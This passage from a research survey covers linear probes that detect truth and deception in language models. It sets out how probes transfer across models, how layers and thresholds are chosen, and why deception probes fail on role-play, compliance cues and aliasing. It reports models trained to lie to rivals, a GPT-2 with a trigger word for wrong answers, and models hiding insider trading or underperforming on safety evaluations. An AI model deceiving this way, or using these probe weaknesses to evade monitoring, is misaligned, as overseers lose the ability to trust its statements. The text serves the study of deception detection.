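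The table gives AUROCs from wider tests. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probe transferred best among the other models, without using labels from the target.

| Property | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
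| Correct option, science (SciQ) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Mathematical solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The high trivia scores may overstate how well the probes detect truth. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, and probes for the model's upcoming choice transferred almost perfectly. A probe that detected only this choice would therefore identify correct answers well on accurate models and badly on others. Consistent with this, transfer of the correct-answer probes had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the target model's accuracy across 36 combinations of dataset and target model.

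Llama 3.2 3B, the model to which probes transferred worst, fits this explanation. It answered only 56% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly, and probes from the other models averaged an AUROC of 0.46 on it. A probe trained on Llama 3.2 3B itself still did well, so the information was present even though the other models' probes did not pick it up.

Transfer between sizes was just as uneven. On general knowledge, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the 70-billion version, whose own probe reached 0.96. A probe from the 70-billion version scored 0.51 on the small model, whose own probe scored 0.68. Good transfer on one task also doesn't predict good transfer on another. Trivia probes transferred well to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, but the probe for correct mathematical solutions scored 0.52 on it, compared with about 0.79 for a probe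 trained on GPT-OSS itself.

### Linear maps and shared lineages

Researchers can also translate between two models' coordinates directly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models*, ran neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For each pair, they fitted a linear map M and an offset b that predict model A's hidden state from model B's:

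h_A ≈ M h_B + b

A probe with weights w scores a state in model A as w·h_A. Substituting the prediction gives

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b

so Mᵀw is the translated probe for model B. These probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. If model B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, the translated one would score between 0.82 and 0.86.

The map requires no labels and doesn't depend on matching angles, but it works only if the same linear relationship holds for neutral text and for the statements being probed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the translated probe kept a larger share of its performance than the translated steering direction kept of its effect, although most of these differences were inconclusive.

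Transfer is easier between models with a common ancestor. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) to detect whether an answer agreed with a given text or image. They scored each head by its probe's accuracy. With similar test data, the scores of a language model and its image-reading descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. The correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna 7B, which descends from LLaMA 2, and the unrelated Mistral 7B.

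The similarity within a lineage is probably because fine-tuning changed the attention weights very little. The low correlation between lineages is harder to interpret, because the comparison pairs heads by position. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same function in the same numbered head, so they could represent agreement with a text in similar ways and still show no correlation.

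Choi and colleagues then looked for a rotation that aligns the two models' probe weights. When they applied the rotated Vicuna probes to Mistral, the correlation with Mistral's own head scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. The models therefore seem to share some structure in different coordinates. The alignment is only partial, and finding it requires probes already fitted to both models, so it doesn't reduce the amount of labeled data needed.

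### The Rift study

Transfer between families looks even better for deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) described hidden states by their relations to other examples, much as Bakker and Louizos did, and applied a deception probe trained on one model family to two others without retraining. The average AUROC was 0.933, but it fell to 0.821 when the way of prompting the model to lie changed along with the family.

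The prompts could explain much of the higher figure. In the main experiments, prompts for lies set up a fictional role-play, while prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions, so a probe could separate the two by recognising the role-play. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest ones, where a probe is more likely to detect the prompt than a decision to deceive. Nyoma acknowledges that the shared template may account for the transfer between topics. The 0.821 is more informative about model families because the probe could no longer rely on one template.

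The study also proposes a measure that needs no trained probe. Put the hidden states of a text's tokens into a matrix, with one row per token. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The residual rank is the share outside the first eight:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma tuned a GPT-2 model to answer questions correctly, except after a trigger word, when it had to answer wrongly. A second GPT-2 model learned only the wrong answers. Both models produced the same errors, but only the first had also learned the correct answers. On wrong answers, its residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times that of the second model, which Nyoma interprets as a conflict between the wrong answer and the correct one the model had learned. In models tuned to follow instructions, role-played lies also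 had a higher residual rank than honest answers to the same questions, in every pair.

Longer prompts also raise the measure. Nyoma controlled for this by repeating "Note:" in the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The ratio between lies and honest answers fell from 1.49 to 1.33, but the two groups still separated perfectly. However, a repeated word adds almost identical rows to the matrix, so this control doesn't match the variety of words in a role-play. A better comparison used a game in which the model either bluffed an opponent or helped a teammate, with prompts of similar length. All 35 bluffs, across two models, had a higher residual rank than the matching honest answers. The instructions still differed, so a prompt that set up a bluffing game but asked for the truth would help separate the effect of deception from that of its setting.

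### Choosing a layer for a new family

Even a probe that transfers well needs new checks before anyone relies on it. The best layer varies a great deal in Cho and colleagues' results for TruthfulQA:

| Model | Best relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 61% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 0.93 |
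| Qwen2.5 14B | 69% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 75% | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, three sizes | 100% | 0.80–0.84 |

The peak layers are less certain than the percentages suggest, because neighbouring layers often score about the same. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, a layer at about 44% of the depth averaged within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer. A fixed middle layer can therefore be a good starting point, but the choice should also depend on how well the probe performs on negated statements and a second dataset. Joining all layers, as Bakker and Louizos do, removes the need to choose one, but whether the probe transfers must still be tested.

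None of these later studies included a masked or diffusion model, so the layers that worked best in them are a poor guide for probing those models. Burns and colleagues' results give some reason to try the middle layers of an encoder. For a diffusion model, the search also has to cover the noise level and whether to probe hidden or visible tokens.

### Choosing a token and a threshold

The best token to probe depends on both the model and the prompt. Marks and Tegmark found a strong truth signal at the full stop in LLaMA 2 13B, but in the largest LLaMA 2 model, whether punctuation summarised a statement depended more on the context. A question such as "Is this correct?" can change both the truth direction and the best token position, so the probe should be trained on prompts that resemble those in use. For unsafe replies, Bakker and Louizos averaged the angles across all tokens of the reply.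 The last token is a less obvious choice in a masked model than in a causal one.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the threshold needs a separate check. Suppose honest replies score between 0 and 2 in the old model, deceptive ones score between 3 and 5, and the threshold is 2.5. If every score is 3 points higher in the new model, the AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold flags every honest reply. The offset w·b in a translated probe can cause this kind of shift.

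A modest drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in detection. On BeaverTails, moving an anchor probe to another model lowered the average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies, the share of unsafe replies the probe caught fell from 82% to 64%. This comparison sets the threshold separately for each target model, so reusing the original model's threshold could give worse results.

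A team can set a new threshold without any examples of deception, because the false-alarm rate depends only on honest replies. It could run the probe on a large sample of trusted replies from the new model and set the threshold above 99% of their scores. Estimating how many deceptive replies the threshold catches is harder, since good models produce few of them. In Bakker and Louizos's tests on BeaverTails, three newer models gave unsafe replies only 1% to 5% of the time, and one test set contained no unsafe replies from OLMo 3.

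## Deception probes and what they detect

A probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily detect deception. A model can say something false by mistake, and it can mislead someone without saying anything false, for example when it answers buyers' questions for a car dealer.

| Reply | False statement | The model represents it as false | Attempt to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
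| "It has never been in a crash", although the model's records list one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It has never been in a crash", because the model's records are wrong | Yes | No | No |
| "It passed its inspection last week", to dodge a question about crashes | No | No | Yes |
| "The Earth is flat", in a role-play that the buyer asked for | Yes | Probably | No |

Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the model represents as false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from the Liars' Bench benchmark, which counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. The model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but it also excludes the misleading remark about the inspection.

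### What pretraining and later training contribute

Pretraining may lead a model to represent all three properties, though not as properties of its own statements. If false statements cluster in text, detecting one helps a model predict the next. Novels and court transcripts also contain liars. To predict what a thief will tell the police and then an accomplice, a model has to keep track of what happened and what the thief wants each listener to believe.

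A pretrained model has no fixed point of view. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the same model can play both a conspiracy theorist and a climate scientist, and later training teaches it to speak by default as a helpful, honest assistant. Before that training, there is no default speaker whose beliefs a statement could contradict.

Later training can also give a model an incentive to mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. The trained model gave the rival a false answer every time.

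### A probe trained on instructions

Most later tests build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example places a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", in the model's reply, after a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers discard the last five tokens of the reply and train a linear probe to identify which prompt the model received. Because the same replies follow both prompts, the probe has to use the instruction's effect on the hidden states rather than the truth of the reply.

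The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe at layer 22 of this model's 80 layers. The original probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in the training data, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flags fiction and role-play.

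Jayabahu points out that the training label records the instruction and not whether the model lied. If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the two labels agree at a rate of

½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

With lying rates of 2% and 80% under the two instructions, the instruction matches whether the model lied in 89% of cases. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies, and probes could still separate the two instructions. The high scores on insider trading suggest that the original probe detects more than its training prompts. They don't show whether it detects lying, an intention to mislead or something else that these situations share.

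### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench from 72,863 lies and honest replies that four chat models wrote, grouped into seven datasets that cover different reasons to lie. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The hardest dataset covers hazardous topics, where a lie is usually a false claim not to know an answer. At layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually scored an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie.

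Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on this dataset but caught none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. Checking only whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC almost as high, 0.916, because 125 of the lies do this and few honest replies do. Some random directions in the hidden states also do about as well, with the top 2.5% scoring above 0.926.

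A comparison limited to replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." controlled for wording. Of these replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The probe scored 0.779, somewhat above the 0.733 threshold for the top 2.5% of random directions. The hidden states therefore seem to contain a signal beyond the words of the reply, but topic could explain part of it because the lies and the honest replies answered different questions.

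They also built two directions without using any lies from the benchmark. The persona direction is the difference between the model's average states when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. The table gives AUROCs at each model's middle layer. The first column of scores is an average over the benchmark datasets available for that model, and the other two columns cover only lies and honest denials that share the same wording.

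| Model | Persona direction, all datasets | Knowledge direction, same wording | Top 2.5% of random directions, same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.899 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.441 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.900 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction comes closest to testing what the model represents as false, because the wording is fixed and whether a denial is a lie depends only on what the model knows. It works on Llama and Mistral but barely works on Qwen. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies, which match the honest replies only in their opening sentence.

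The persona direction fails on Qwen, and the reason is unclear. Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its role-play replies, compared with 69% for Llama. Rewriting the prompts raised Qwen's figure to 69%, but the direction still transferred between datasets less well than ordinary supervised probes (0.469 against 0.559).

### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe could also fail because the model represents lying non-linearly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests this with a probe that can multiply pairs of features, which would let it compute their XOR. The researchers trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 with data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The last column of the table gives a reference score from a linear probe trained on half of each test dataset. This probe reads the model's state after a follow-up question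 about whether the reply was deceptive. All scores are AUROCs for probes at 20% or 66% of the model's depth.

| Kind of lie | Linear, 20% | Linear, 66% | Non-linear, 20% | Non-linear, 66% | Reference, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers under pressure to cause harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
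| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The non-linear probe is usually no better than the linear one. The reference probe is linear and does much better, so a flat boundary can separate lies from honest replies within each dataset, at least after the follow-up question. The other probes seem to do worse because their training data lead them to a different boundary. The reference scores are inflated, though, because a probe trained on one dataset can also learn its topics and phrasing.

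No single depth is best for every kind of lie. The linear probe scores higher at deeper layers on the first two datasets, but its score on wrong answers falls from 0.64 to 0.31. The 66% position is based on *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), which reports only a slight decline after the middle layers.

The best training data also varied by dataset, with omissions working best on some and fabrications or exaggerations on others. Training on all three together was never best.

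### The choice of instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much each design choice matters by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts in the replies, the tokens and the layer. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. The prompt pair explained 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B.

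These shares depend on the range of options tested. The researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma, all from the middle of the network or later. In experiments on Llama by Al Zami and colleagues, moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 raised its AUROC on denials of hazardous knowledge from 0.109 to 0.936. A team may therefore still need to search over layers, despite the small share attributed to them here.

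The researchers then looked for better prompt pairs, including some written for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives the average AUROC on Gemma across ten test datasets, along with the AUROCs for three of them.

| Test | Standard prompt pair | Best pair for the kind of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |
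| Convincing a listener of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A single probe chosen for its average performance reached 0.721, a gain of only 0.032 over the standard pair. Matching the probe to the dataset gave a gain of 0.108, but the researchers used the test results to choose the best match, which inflates the figure. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance. Linear probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the limit on performance is again the choice of direction.

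### Role-play and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models. Each question has a correct reply from the default assistant and a false one from the character. They count the false reply as a lie because it contradicts what the assistant would normally say. Under a stricter definition that requires an attempt to mislead, a requested role-play isn't deception, and a probe that doesn't flag it may be working as intended.

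In the first version of the test, the correct reply follows an assistant prompt and the false one follows a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second version, both replies follow the character prompt. A separate compliance test uses simple questions with a required answer format, such as square brackets, and pairs a correct answer that breaks the format with a wrong answer that follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking correct replies above false ones.

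| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies from DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
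| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All these probes look useful when the prompts differ, but the instruction probe and the "Did you lie?" probe fall below chance when the prompt is the same. One possible reason comes from the compliance test, where the earlier probes give high truth scores to answers that follow instructions, even wrong ones.

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions where the system prompt orders a wrong answer, so the correct answer disobeys the instruction. Its perfect score on the compliance test is expected because the researchers designed the training data to remove compliance as a cue. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because none of them appeared in training. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost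 perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character prompt.

### Why a truth probe can fall below chance

Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game shows how this can happen even when the model still represents the truth. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Suppose a hidden state contains two features, the truth t and the prescribed answer a, each coded as 1 or −1.

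| Listener | t | a | 0.8t + 0.2a | 0.2t + 0.8a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Rival | −1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

In conversations with an ally, t and a are always equal, so a probe trained only on these examples gets the same labels whether its intended target is the truth or the prescribed answer. Both probes in the table fit the training data perfectly, and testing them on more conversations with allies doesn't distinguish them.

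With a rival, a is the opposite of t. The first probe still ranks the answers by truth and has an AUROC of 1, while the second ranks them in reverse and has an AUROC of 0. More generally, any probe trained only on allies satisfies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

when tested on rivals. A truth score of 0.1 is therefore the same result as a score of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls the agreement between the two labels perfect aliasing. Such a score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth, because the probe may have been tracking the prescribed answer from the start.

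The remedy is to train the probe on cases where the labels differ. In the Gemma 2 9B model trained to lie to rivals, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement, but the truth was clearly still linearly readable.

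The probe trained on allies ranked rivals' answers correctly at earlier layers and reversed the ranking only at later ones. This fits the general tendency of later layers to represent the output. But Jayabahu randomly changed which letters stood for 0 and 1, so the probe was not simply reading the next token.

Aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. In two other models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Small changes to a prompt can also affect the score. For one version of the instructions in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on that version scored 0.080 on rivals, while one trained on a different version scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

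The experiment's main weakness is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only read a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both listeners stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it read a computed result. But no model deceived reliably in this version.

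*Beyond Liars' Bench* attributes the scores near 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge to an inverted internal representation of lying. Aliasing is another possible explanation, though Jayabahu did not test this benchmark. The probe may instead track something, such as a cautious tone, that accompanied honesty in its training data but accompanies lying in this dataset.

### Base models and their tuned versions

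The most direct way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training is to compare a model before and after tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two tuned versions and found very similar truth directions. When they applied probes from the base model to the instruction-tuned model, accuracy on six datasets of simple facts ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of the tuned model's own probes. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

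Tuning changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction. The tuned Llama model refused every harmless request in the test when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's was added. Pretraining therefore seems to produce most of the truth direction, while tuning reshapes the representation of refusal.

Aliasing complicates the first finding. The prompts gave four worked examples, then asked the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". The truth and the prescribed answer always agreed, so the shared direction could represent either. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) adds some support from another dataset, TruthfulQA. Its probes transferred almost perfectly between four base models and their tuned versions when the researchers included task prompts in fitting the map between models.

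Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that tuning had a larger effect on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on these lies. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B to 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Tuning seems to move the hidden states for these lies away from those for ordinary falsehoods, which would make a probe trained on facts less useful for detecting them.

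The information remained linearly readable in the chat model. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies together did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. In one of these kinds, the prompt tells the model to act dishonestly, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained only on that kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts.

Training models to reason may make deception easier to detect. Boxo and colleagues found that probes detected deception with 70% to 80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion parameters, and with over 90% accuracy in the reasoning-tuned versions. The reasoning models may represent deception more clearly, or they may identify false answers more reliably.

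### Diffusion chat models

No published study appears to have tested a deception probe on a diffusion chat model. The closest evidence concerns wrong answers. *HIVE* compares its own detector with contrast-consistent search, which finds truth directions without labels, on the tuned versions of Dream and LLaDA. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for detecting wrong answers to questions from two datasets. The text-only detector is a 7-billion-parameter language model that the researchers fine-tuned to judge answers.

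| Model and questions | Contrast-consistent search | Text-only detector | HIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, TriviaQA | 88.8 | 88.5 | 92.4 |
| Dream, Natural Questions | 81.3 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 84.3 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| LLaDA, Natural Questions | 81.5 | 81.1 | 85.7 |

The hidden states of both models help predict wrong answers, and HIVE's combination of hidden states and text predicts them better than text alone. But an answer counts as wrong whether or not the model represents it as false, so these results don't show whether hidden states can reveal lying.

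### How much depends on the pretraining objective

Differences in pretraining objective can't explain why these deception results vary, because all the models tested learned by next-token prediction. On Llama 3.3 70B alone, probe AUROCs range from 0.12 on denied knowledge to 0.999 on some of the original tests. The persona direction scores 0.90 on Llama and 0.44 on Qwen, although both are causal chat models of about the same size. The probe's training examples, the kind of lie and the layer explain much of the variation within a model. Differences between models could come from their pretraining data, architecture or later tuning.

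The objective could still affect problems that all these models share. In a causal model, the state at the end of a prompt helps predict the reply, so a truth probe at that position can easily detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth. A diffusion model such as LLaDA predicts from the states at the masked tokens. Aliasing may therefore be stronger at those tokens than at the visible words of the prompt, but no one seems to have tested this.

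A suitable test would run the ally-and-rival game on a causal model and a diffusion model that differ only in their pretraining objective. Researchers could train probes with and without the rival examples and compare them at visible and masked tokens. They would also need to ensure that the two models lie equally often, because Jayabahu's results show that a probe's score can change with the model's behaviour even when the model's pretraining stays the same.
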